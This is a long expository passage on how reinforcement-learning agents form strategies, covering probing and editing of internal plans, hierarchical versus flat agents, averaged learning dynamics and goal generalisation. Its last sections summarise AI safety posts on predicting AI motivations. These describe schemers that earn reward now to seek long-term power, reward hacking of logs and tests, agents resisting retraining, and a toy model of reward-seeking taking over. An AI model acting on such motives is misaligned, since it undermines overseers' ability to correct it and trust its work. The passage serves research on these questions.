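An experimenter would show that something inside the agent corresponds to its strategy by finding an internal state that appears before the actions it concerns, and editing it so that the agent competently carries out a different course of action. That new course of action would have to include steps that nobody edited.

The corridor agent fails this test. If someone changes its stored values so that it prefers to advance from cell 5, it steps into cell 4, where the old values still apply, and steps back again. It keeps shuttling between the two cells because its table stores only individual steps, not whole journeys. In the Sokoban agent, changing the arrows on a few squares sends it along a different route, and it still finishes the level. A rhyme passes the test if replacing "rabbit" with "green" also changes the middle of the line so that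 ending on "green" makes sense.

By this standard, the forager's forecasts of its own position might be a plan, but this hasn't been shown, because the evidence for them comes from probes. The same caution applies to agents built from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extracted plans and maps of the surroundings from the activations of one such agent as it navigated. To show that the agent follows those plans, a researcher would have to change one and see the agent go somewhere else.

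*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims that a new mechanism has emerged. It requires a feature that predicts the ability, a deletion that removes it, an edit that restores it, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts when it will appear. The Sokoban studies come close to meeting the first three requirements, but they offer no model that would have predicted the early appearance of planning. They found it by checking saved copies of the agent.

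## Whether built-in hierarchy still helps

The Sokoban agent plans routes many moves long without built-in levels, and the forager searches a large landscape with a single policy. On some long tasks, though, agents with a manager and a worker do far better than flat agents. A flat policy could in principle do just as well whenever the agent can see everything relevant, so the levels must make learning easier in some way. Several groups have tried to work out how, and whether a flat agent can get the same benefit without them.

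### Taking the benefits apart

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested agents on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The ant had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or push the block to a target through a maze. In their best hierarchical agent, the manager picked a place for the ant to go every ten steps, and the worker earned more reward the closer the ant got to it. Flat agents made almost no progress on any of the four tasks in 10 million steps.

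As with the warehouse robot, the levels could help with exploration, or they could help with training by moving value back in longer steps. They might also make training easier because the value of a place is simpler to learn than the value of a force at a joint.

To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, with 70% of its training experience coming from its own attempts and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent could therefore learn from what good exploration had found, but only at the level of single joint forces. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. For this it needed multi-step targets, which add the rewards of several steps (here three) to an estimate of the rest. The update for options has a target of the same form, but the shadow agent still chose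 one action at a time.

The team then gave flat agents better ways to explore:

- "Explore & Exploit" has one policy for the task and another that practises walking to random places. Every few steps the program picks one of them to act, the task policy with probability 0.8.
- "Switching Ensemble" has five policies that all learn from the task's reward. The program picks one at random and lets it act for several steps.

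Two agents without a manager each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, so most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration.

These agents aren't completely flat, though. Each contains several policies and a clock that switches between them, and they did worse when the researchers merged the policies into one network. Explore & Exploit also depends on the designer knowing that places make useful goals. The experiments show that an agent can do without a manager, but the designers still had to build in exploration that lasts for many steps. Nachum and colleagues add that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and didn't test whether skills carry over to new tasks.

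### When there is nothing to explore

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until training is over, so hierarchy can't help it explore better. Hierarchical agents still often outperform non-hierarchical ones in this setting, which led Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, to doubt that exploration fully explains hierarchy's advantage.

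*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flat agents only need more data. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The training data were recordings of scripted programs that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, without using the goals of the later tests. The largest datasets held 1 billion steps, about a thousand times the usual number.

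Four standard flat methods often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. These are the success rates with 1 billion steps:

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard flat method on each task | 0% | 19% | 16% | 62% |
| Flat, with multi-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% | 82% |
| Two levels, imitation only | 27% | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| SHARSA, two levels | 21% | 96% | 71% | 48% |

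(The humanoid figures come from a fifth of the way through training, the others from the end.)

SHARSA is the team's own method, and its name adds an H, for "high-level", to Sarsa. It works in three steps:

1. A network that imitates the recordings proposes 32 situations the agent might be in 50 steps later (25 in the puzzles).
2. A value function, trained with a multi-step version of Sarsa, picks the best of them as the subgoal.
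3. Another imitating network chooses single actions that lead to the subgoal.

The results are uneven across goals. Each average covers five test goals, and SHARSA's 21% with the cubes comes almost entirely from one goal, which it reached 99% of the time. The best flat methods' 19% on the smaller puzzle also comes from a single goal. With eight cubes, using two levels raised the agent from solving nothing to solving roughly one problem in five, which is a real gain but far from mastering the task.

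Park and colleagues also tried flat networks up to 35 times as large (591 million weights). Larger networks helped on some tasks but never with the eight cubes. Changing the architecture, learning rate, batch size and several other settings also didn't fix the problem across the four tasks.

### Why one-step updates struggle with long tasks

The team's explanation is that small errors add up. The target of a one-step update contains another estimate, which is itself slightly wrong. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and no discounting, and each target adds an error of 0.01. The value of the last step is then too high by 0.01, the one before it by 0.02, and the first by 10. If each target instead covers 50 steps, only 20 errors add up, and the first value is too high by 0.2.

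Park and colleagues tested this on a task much like the twenty rooms with two levers, but with 256 to 4,096 rooms. A wrong choice sent the agent back to the first room. The training data covered every room and both choices equally, so the agent never had to find the way by luck. As the number of rooms grew, an agent with one-step targets got worse faster than one with 64-step targets. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

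This is good evidence for the explanation, because it traces a failure on long tasks to a specific property of the updates. But it isn't evidence that an agent needs levels, since the agent with 64-step targets was flat. The standard method that reached 62% in the humanoid maze also fits the explanation, because it learns in the same way as the critic of the robot arm with one distant goal, not from one-step targets.

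Hierarchy may also make the policy easier to learn. Even with perfect values, a flat policy has to learn the right action for every combination of situation and distant goal, which can be very complicated. A manager only has to learn where to go next, and a worker how to get somewhere nearby. Park and colleagues did not test this idea separately, relying instead on earlier work and their main results. The cube results support it, because the flat agent stayed at 0% with multi-step targets alone, while two levels of plain imitation reached 27%. The humanoid maze results point the other way, at least early in training, when the flat agent with multi-step targets was well ahead of SHARSA.

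### Levels in training but not in the agent

Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy with the help of a worker and then discarded the worker. They started from two reasons why nearby goals are easier to learn from.

The value function gives a clearer signal about nearby goals. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount rate is 0.99. A step in the right direction raises the value by about 0.008 when the goal is 25 steps away, but by only about 0.0000004 when it is 1,000 steps away. A neural network's errors can easily hide the smaller increase.

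Recordings also contain better examples for nearby goals than for distant ones. A robot that wanders around a maze for an hour rarely takes a good route from one end to the other, but many short stretches of its path are good routes to wherever they end. Zhou and Kao noticed this when they gave a flat policy only the clearer signal. That policy reached 55% in a large ant maze, compared with 16% for a simple flat method and 90% for a hierarchical one, so the signal explained only part of the gap.

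Their method, SAW, first learns a value function V and then trains a worker on subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. Finally, it trains a flat policy for distant goals to choose the same actions as the worker. Each lesson uses a situation s, the distant goal g, and a subgoal w that the recording actually reached soon after s. The lesson has the weight

e^(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where β sets how strongly the weights favour good subgoals. With β = 1, a subgoal that raises the value from −50 to −48 gets a weight of e², or about 7.4. One that lowers it to −51 gets about 0.37. The flat policy therefore learns about twenty times as much from the worker's actions in the first case, and no manager has to invent subgoals.

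Zhou and Kao compared SAW with HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, on 20 datasets. SAW scored higher on 14 of them and was never more than three percentage points behind on the other six. Some of the results were:

| Task | SAW (flat) | HIQL (two levels) | Best other flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 65% | 16% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40% | 6% | 40% |
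| Robot arm, three cubes | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Ant, giant maze, from camera images | 10% | 6% | 47% |

The humanoid result is impressive, since that maze can take 3,000 steps to cross. We can learn less about levels from the cube results, because a standard flat method did as well as SAW. In the last row, another flat method beat both by a wide margin.

The two papers hardly conflict over whether long tasks need hierarchy. Both found that agents struggle to learn about distant goals directly from single steps, and both solved this by having the agent learn about shorter stretches. Park and colleagues often got the best results by keeping two levels when the agent acts, whereas Zhou and Kao used the worker only in training. Their tests also differed, since Zhou and Kao used the benchmark's much smaller standard datasets and no more than three cubes, and Park and colleagues didn't test SAW. The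 eight-cube task remains the strongest case for keeping both levels, but neither paper shows how a flattened policy would do on it.

An agent's flatness is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody designed its strategy. SAW acts with a single policy, but its designers supplied the worker, the distance to the subgoals and the rule for weighting them, none of which is visible in the finished agent.

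### Subgoals that nobody asked for

In all these methods, researchers designed the agent to learn about subgoals. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals in a network that was not designed to form them.

Their tasks require visiting coloured squares in a set order. In one version, the agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and a few walls. In the other, the ant must control its eight joints to walk to the colours. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence.

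The researchers recorded expert agents working on short lists. In the grid, each list joined three of four fixed pairs of colours, such as 0-1, 4-5 and 2-3. A network then learned to predict what the expert would do and see next. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels showing which colour or pair the expert was heading for.

Probes could nonetheless read the current subgoal from the network's activations. In the grid, a probe picked the right pair out of four about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onward. An expert's first few steps often fit several destinations, which makes the right pair hard to identify at first. The probe's confidence in the right pair rose as the expert got further along.

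### Steering the network

As with the Sokoban agent, a probe can't show that the network uses the information. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore changed the activations e at one layer with this rule:

e ← e + Ue

Here U is a table of numbers that sets how much of each activation to add to each of the others. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with values 1 and 2, and U adds half of the second to the first. The activations become 2 and 2, and the later layers use these new values. The real networks have 256 activations per layer.

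The team trained one table U for each subgoal, using subgoal labels for this part of the experiment and leaving the network's weights unchanged. They then switched the tables on in the right order for a new, longer list of subgoals. The steered network completed the list with a high success rate, even though it joined the subgoals in orders that had not appeared in training. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could still decode the subgoal from later layers. Presumably the later layers have already begun to turn the subgoal into specific movements.

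This goes further than Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network, which kept track of subroutines in its internal activity. Here an experimenter can separate the subroutines and recombine them in a new order.

### Learning when to switch

Somebody still had to say which subgoal came next. The researchers handed that job to a second network, which they call a metacontroller, and gave it no labels. At each step it proposes a short code z̃ₜ and combines it with the code already in use:

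zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The second network then turns zₜ into a table U, which steers the first network. The switch βₜ lies between 0 and 1. Real codes have eight numbers, but a code with one number shows how the switch works. If the old code is 4 and the proposal is 10, then β = 0 keeps the 4, β = 1 replaces it with the 10, and β = 0.5 gives 7. A skill lasts for many steps when β stays close to 0.

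The training aims to make this sum small over all the steps of a recording:

−ln p(aₜ) + αDₜ

The first term is small when the steered network gives a high probability to the expert's actual action aₜ. The second term penalizes the information in the proposals. Each proposal is a random draw from a bell curve that the second network produces, and Dₜ measures how far that curve is from a standard one. The weight α sets the size of the penalty.

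During training, the part that makes the proposals receives the whole recording, including what happens later. The first steps towards red may be the same as the first steps towards green, so only the rest of the path shows which one the expert was after. This part could use the recording to pass on every action in advance, but proposals are penalized for departing from the standard curve. The second network therefore does better to send one useful code per subgoal and let the switch ignore the proposals in between, which can then stay at the standard curve without penalty. The switch receives only the past, so it still works after training, when the rest of the path is not available.

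No rule required the switch to be all-or-nothing, but after training it stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. But the codes only partly controlled the ant. Adding a code for "go to blue" mid-walk raised the share of attempts that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a step from one colour to another that never occurred in training, adding a code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

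### One chance in a million

In the final test, the grid agent had to visit six pairs of colours in a row, and none of the five transitions between pairs had occurred in the training lists. When the first network chose its own actions, it completed such tasks about once in a million attempts. Fine-tuning it by reward, much as developers fine-tune language models, therefore gave it almost no successes to learn from. The network kept producing the kinds of sequence it had seen in the recordings.

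Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a new policy to choose codes, a method they call internal RL. The policy receives the first network's past and current activations, chooses a code, and chooses another only when the switch triggers. Everything else stays fixed and acts as part of the environment. If each of the four pairs had a code that always worked, random choice would get all six right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The actual codes are less reliable, but this calculation shows why the search becomes so much shorter.

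Internal RL learned to complete the task most of the time in both environments. None of the alternatives did so within a million episodes:

| Alternative | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning single actions by reward | Whether the first network needs the codes |
| CompILE, an earlier method for dividing recordings into skills | Whether it matters that the second network reads the first one's activations |
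| A switch fixed at 1, so that the code changes at every step | Whether codes need to last |
| Training both networks together | Whether the first network has to stay fixed |

The most informative agent is the one with the switch fixed at 1. It succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, so its problem wasn't exploration. It probably didn't improve because the reward at the end of a 60-step episode was used to adjust 60 choices, most of which made little difference, whereas an agent that holds its codes makes only about six. Nachum and colleagues had found that hierarchy gave almost no training benefit once a flat agent used multi-step targets. Those targets wouldn't help here, because this method already gives every choice credit for the final reward. The problem is the noise from adjusting so many choices, which holding codes reduces.

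The results summarise 30 runs of internal RL per environment, using three second networks for each of ten versions of the first network. The team reports the median run and the middle half of the runs, so a minority could have done much worse. For each method, they chose the settings with the best median result. They divided the ant's scores by 0.7 because the experts completed its final task only 70% of the time.

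### Training both networks together

The comparison with joint training supports both sides of the dispute. Both networks started from scratch in the grid, while in the ant task the first network had already learned to predict actions but could still change. At most settings of α, the switch fired once at the beginning and never again, and later learning from reward hardly ever succeeded.

This happened even though joint training met its objective. A first network that can still change probably learns to unpack one code into an entire route, so it doesn't need another. When the network is frozen, its activations are already organised by subgoal, and subgoals are the most efficient thing to send. Similarly, the option-critic's levels disappear because its updates do nothing to preserve levels that aren't needed to meet the objective.

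The main evidence for the emergence view is that the subgoals existed before anyone built the second network. Predicting one action at a time had been enough to produce them, and joint training, which was meant to produce skills directly, lost them. Supporters of the design view can point out that the first network couldn't use its own subgoals to explore. To make that possible, researchers had to add a switch, a penalty on information, and access to the future during training, and they had to freeze one network at the right time.

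The designers also did much to shape the subgoals. They built the tasks by stringing subgoals together, so their experts headed for one after another. The grid experts followed shortest paths the designers had computed. The ant experts learned with the help of directions along the shortest route and extra reward for following them. A network that has to predict such experts will do better if it infers where they are going. We could therefore have predicted the subgoals from the data without following any updates, but we can't conclude that an agent learning from reward alone would form them. The second network also did better with cleaner recordings, although the first formed its subgoals even when the experts sometimes acted at random.

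Kobayashi and colleagues also did not test a flat agent with a better way to explore. Nachum and colleagues closed most of the gap between flat and hierarchical agents on their ant tasks by letting several flat policies take turns. A reward for each correct colour might also help, as the reward for each open door did in the twenty rooms. Kobayashi and colleagues left out such rewards on purpose, because in many real problems nobody knows what counts as progress. Their result is strong evidence that varying single actions is a hopeless way to search for a long sequence, but flat agents can search in other ways.

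## Whether strategies can be predicted from the updates

Predicting the corridor agent's strategy from its updates took only a few lines of arithmetic. But most agents learn from thousands of noisy updates, and following those one by one is the same as running the program. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description of learning that leaves out the noise or most of the weights.

### Averaging the updates

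Suppose an agent only has to choose among a few actions, with no states to keep track of. It stores a number θᵢ for each action i and picks that action with probability

πᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ

If it picks action A and receives the reward r_A, the policy-gradient update raises θ_A by α r_A (1 − π_A) and lowers every other θᵢ by α r_A πᵢ. Any single update depends on which action the agent happened to pick. Weighting each possible update by its probability gives the average change in θᵢ:

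α [πᵢ rᵢ (1 − πᵢ) − πᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ rⱼ] = α πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. An action's probability rises if its reward is above this average, and it rises faster the more often the agent already picks that action.

Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, averages Q-learning in a similar way. The agent picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where a larger β makes it greedier. An update adds αδ(a) to Q(a), where δ(a) is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and this multiplies e^(βQ(a)) by e^(αβδ(a)). With the average gap δ̄ in place of the noisy one, the new probabilities are

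π_new(a) = π(a) e^(αβδ̄(a)) / Σ_b π(b) e^(αβδ̄(b))

If later states don't matter, δ̄(a) = r(a) − ln π(a)/β. The second term replaces the old estimate Q(a), which the probabilities determine up to a constant that cancels. This term also favours rare actions, so the agent never quite stops exploring.

For the slot machine whose arms pay 1 and 2, with α = 0.1 and β = 5, the agent's choice probabilities can be calculated without simulating any pulls. An agent that starts at 50% picks the better arm with probability 62% after one update, 72% after two and 96% after ten, and settles at 99.3% in the long run.

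Without the exploration term, and with small steps, the equation becomes

change in π(a) ≈ αβ π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which biologists use for animals that differ in some inherited behaviour. In biology, π(a) is the share of the population that behaves in way a, and r(a) is how well those animals reproduce. For a learning agent, π(a) is instead the probability that the agent chooses action a. Börgers and Sarin had already derived the equation from an even simpler learning rule called cross-learning.

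### Three rules and three predictions

All three equations predict that the agent will choose an action less often if its reward is below average, which is easy to guess from the rewards alone. Their predictions differ when two actions are equally good. Suppose the agent starts by picking action A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90%. A and B each give a reward of 1, and C gives 0.

| Averaged equation | Probability of A | Probability of B | When |
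|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 91.5% | 7.5% | When C has fallen to 1% |
| Replicator | 59.4% | 39.6% | When C has fallen to 1% |
| Q-learning with the exploration term, β = 5 | 49.8% | 49.8% | In the long run |

The replicator equation multiplies A and B by the same factor at every step, so their ratio stays at 6 to 4. The exploration term shifts probability toward the rarer of the two until they are equal. The policy gradient has an extra factor of πᵢ in its update, so the one that starts ahead increases its lead. The task, the rewards and the starting policy are the same in all three rows, so predicting their different outcomes requires knowing the updates.

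### A small gamble

Barfuss tests the averaged Q-learning equation on a game with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, but otherwise gives no reward and causes a collapse into the degraded state. There the agent receives no reward, and only the safe action can restore the prosperous state, with a 10% chance per step.

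The risky action gives an average immediate reward of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But with a discount rate of 0.9, always playing safe is worth 5, while taking the risky action whenever the state is good is worth only about 4.1. The risky policy becomes better if the discount rate is below about 0.81. The agent starts by playing safe 20% of the time in both states, and the averaged equation predicts that it will play safe almost always after 100 updates.

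Barfuss compared this with a learner that keeps its policy fixed for K steps, then makes one update from everything it saw. With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. Each setting had ten runs of 100 updates:

- At K = 50, the learner never learned to play safe in the prosperous state.
- At K = 500, it did, but it took a different path there from the one the equation predicts.
- At K = 5,000, the learner and the equation matched almost perfectly.

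A short calculation suggests why small batches fail. With its starting policy, the agent collapses often and recovers rarely, so it spends only about a ninth of its time in the prosperous state. A batch of 50 steps therefore contains about one example of a safe action in that state, which is too few for a reliable average.

Making the step size very small also averages out the noise. Barfuss notes that for ordinary Q-learning the resulting equation still doesn't quite match the program, because the program updates frequently chosen actions more than others. Other researchers fixed the mismatch by changing the algorithm to fit the equation, which helps theorists but is less useful for predicting the original agent.

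The equations can also predict that learning will never settle. In Barfuss's penalty-kick game, two agents, a kicker and a keeper, each choose left or right. With one group of settings, both end up choosing at random, and with another, their policies cycle forever. The batch learner reproduced both outcomes once its batches were large enough. But these results apply only to agents that store what they learn in a table, and Barfuss says that neither the equations nor the batch learner scales to more complex environments.

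### When luck picks the strategy

Averaging also leaves out chance events that change the final outcome. Suppose that A and B start at 5% each. The averaged policy-gradient equation keeps them tied, because nothing favours either. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, simulates individual runs from such a tie. If the agent happens to try A first, A becomes more likely, so the agent tries it more often. Many runs end with the agent strongly favouring one of the two actions.

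The averaged equation is right about the tie across many runs, since about half go each way, but it is wrong about almost every individual agent. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce the spread, as in Barfuss's game, but chance always has to break a perfect tie, so no one can predict more than the odds of each outcome.

Chance plays a similar part in some language models. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to use rewards to learn when to switch to an option that was rare in their earlier training. How often a model had tried the switch at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the training run as a whole improved was a much better predictor.

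### Learning to reach a target, then to go straight

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves the averaged policy-gradient equations outright for one simple kind of pursuit. The agent sees some information about a moving target, such as its velocity, then commits to a sequence of moves. It earns a high reward if it ends up close to the target, minus a small penalty for effort.

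Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the target's effective size. In the simplest version, where the target is always in the same place and the effort cost is negligible, E changes at the rate

dE/dt = −k E e^(−E/2)

where k is a constant. Close to the target, the last factor is near 1 and the error shrinks quickly. Far away, the agent hardly ever hits anything and so has little to learn from. An agent that starts four target sizes away initially closes the gap at a relative rate about 1,800 times slower than one that starts one size away. This is the same trouble as in the twenty rooms with two levers, but now with an exact formula for how bad it is.

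The equations also predict, without a training run, that an observer would see the agent first learn to catch its target and later learn to do so efficiently. The agent's main reward depends only on where it ends up, so this reward pushes all its moves in the same direction until the endpoint is right, however crooked the path. Only the effort penalty straightens the path. If the main reward acts at a rate of 0.99 and the effort penalty at 0.01, the endpoint improves at their sum, 1, while the crookedness shrinks at 0.01.

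*The RL Perceptron* (Patel et al., 2023) likewise reduces learning in a simple model with many inputs to a closed set of equations, which show delayed learning when rewards are sparse. These are real derivations, but they depend on agents that are very easy to analyze. Vastola and Rajan's agent can't react to anything once it has started moving, and it has separate weights for every time step. The forager and the hide-and-seek teams have neither property.

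### Agents that pursue coloured shapes

With large networks, researchers can try to predict behaviour from a few quantities they define themselves rather than from the weights. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* for 298 agents that navigate small mazes. Each maze is a new 8-by-8 grid containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as an image, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for every other step.

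Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others did the same, then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Like the forager, the agents learned by PPO. Their networks had about 4.8 million weights.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a training goal, and tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. The agents had never had to choose between two goals in training, so they might have behaved erratically.

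The agents' preferences were mostly consistent with one another. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the gap between two scores determines how often the agent prefers one object to the other. If an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The preferences are therefore coherent enough to count as a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because 24 scores summarise most of the information in 276 results.

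Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Black mattered least, perhaps because the walls were black too. Preferences also depended on the goals an agent had trained on earlier. An agent that had trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue things and diamonds. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, but it valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

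### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten hidden variables, one for each colour and shape. A separate policy-gradient rule updates these variables during simulated training.

Write w for the list of ten variables, and φ for a list that has a 1 for each feature of an object and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

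where S, the saliency matrix, sets how strongly training affects each feature and how far one feature spills over into another. The modelled agent reaches a lone goal with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training pushes w uphill on

J = p + τ h(p)

The second term rewards some randomness. Its factor h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, and τ sets its weight. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv. By the chain rule, the uphill direction for w is therefore

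(1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ

Only the first factor can reach zero, and it does so when v = 1/τ. Training therefore keeps moving w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal has exactly that value. If w₀ is the starting point, the endpoint is w₀ + cSᵀφ for some number c. Setting the goal's value to 1/τ and solving for c gives

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is a projection, because it moves w by the shortest route to the set of points where the goal has its target value. Training divides the gap between the goal's current value and its target among the goal's features. The formula covers mazes without distractors and assumes that each stage runs to completion.

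### A red cross, then a red ring

In the simplest version, S is the identity matrix, so all features are learned equally fast and learning one doesn't affect the others. Every variable starts at 0 and the target value is 2, so τ is 0.5.

1. The agent trains on a red cross. Its value is 0, so it falls short by 2. Two features share that equally, which gives red 1 and cross 1.
2. The agent trains on a red ring. Red already supplies 1, so the ring falls short by only 1. Sharing that adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring.

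The final values are red 1.5, cross 1 and ring 0.5. The value for crosses stayed at 1 through the second stage, which contained no crosses, while the shared value for red grew. The value for rings is half what training on red rings alone would have produced, because red already predicted part of the reward. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal for food if an older one already predicts it.

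In the example, the red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2. In a maze with both, this agent should go to the cross about 59% of the time, to the ring 36% and to neither one 5%, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. If the training stages were reversed, it should prefer the ring. With two goals that share no feature, such as a blue cross and a red ring, the order would make no difference. Brown and Young saw strong order effects in their real agents only when the goals shared a feature.

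The matrix fitted to real agents is less tidy. If the variables start at zero, about two thirds of a red cross's value goes to the shape and one third to the colour.

### How well it predicts

| Prediction | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
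| Same method, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

(A perfect prediction has an error of 0. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices.)

The results in the right-hand column are more impressive because the method was developed without any agents that had two training stages, yet it still predicted what a second stage would do. It also identified the object the agent preferred in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how one counts the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

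But the rival predictor in the second row, which treats both stages as if they had happened at once, does nearly as well. Most of the success in these mazes therefore comes from knowing which goals an agent trained on, and little comes from knowing their order. Order does affect the agents, and it matters more in the right-hand column, but even there it accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement over guessing.

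The method also has 57 parameters (55 in the matrix, plus τ and the starting value) that Brown and Young fitted to the choices of trained agents, so someone has to train many agents before predicting the next one. Each agent had only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is luck of the kind Geodesic describes. All the agents shared one architecture and one learning algorithm, and the method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

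The method also simulates a substitute for the agent's own updates. Its ten variables follow a policy gradient, but nobody has shown that anything in the 4.8 million weights corresponds to them. The substitute updates behave much like the real ones, which may be enough for forecasting, but the method does not derive the strategy from the real updates.

### Which motivations survive training

People who worry about powerful AI systems want to predict what such a system will be trying to do after training, which is harder than predicting a preference for crosses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, analyzes this in terms of what training selects for.

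Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes the AI reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern gains influence if the actions it makes more likely lead to high reward. To predict whether a pattern will gain influence, the forecaster draws a causal graph from actions through test results and reward to the AI's behaviour after training, then checks whether the pattern's actions cause the pattern to survive.

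Suppose a coding agent is motivated to make the reward number in its log files high. If it edits the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit doesn't reinforce this motivation. If the agent can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests. That raises both the logged number and the training reward, so training strengthens the motivation. The same motivation can therefore grow stronger or fade, depending on what the agent can do.

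The post describes three kinds of motivation that would do as well as possible in training:

- wanting reward, or something close to it that helps the pattern survive
- wanting something later on, such as long-term power, and earning reward now in order to get there (the post calls such an AI a schemer)
- a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reward model in another, that together earn full marks.

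This helps rule out some motivations, but it leaves three candidates that may behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. To choose among them, a forecaster needs to know which patterns are likely to arise, and the graph doesn't show that. New situations can help tell them apart. For example, developers could credibly offer a high reward for some harmful act. An agent that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence might refuse for fear of being retrained. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, identifies a larger gap in the model, which leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations.

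### When reward-seeking takes over

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, turns part of this into arithmetic. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it uses habits specific to the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the expected reward is

R = p s + (1 − p) l

where s is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and l that of the others. The post calls these the reward-seeking skill and the local skill. Both improve with practice, and each gets practice only when the AI uses it.

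Suppose p is 1%, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3, so reward-seeking works twice as well as the local habits. Let p, s and l each depend on a separate number through the same S-shaped curve that set the probabilities for Brown and Young's agents, and let training adjust those three numbers by gradient ascent on R. The gradient for reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.003. The gradient for the local skill is (1 − p) l (1 − l), or about 0.21, which is 70 times as large. Because the local habits get nearly all the practice, their skill passes 0.6 long before reward-seeking becomes common, and training then drives reward-seeking out.

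A larger variety of tasks can reverse this. If a tendency to think about reward transfers fully between tasks, while skills don't transfer at all, then training on N tasks multiplies the push on reward-seeking by N without changing the push on each local skill. With the numbers above, reward-seeking takes over once there are more than about 120 tasks. If it starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it needs about 1,200. This roughly inverse relationship appears as a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The post reports such lines for its simulations, including ones where tasks differ in their starting skills and in how much they resemble each other, and calls them scaling laws.

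So far, these laws have been shown only for the toy model. The post assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, and that getting better at a task by habit doesn't make the AI better at it when it is thinking about reward. The result also depends on reward-seeking starting out more skilled than its rivals and transferring at least as well as they do. A reader points out in a comment that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety should favour many general abilities.

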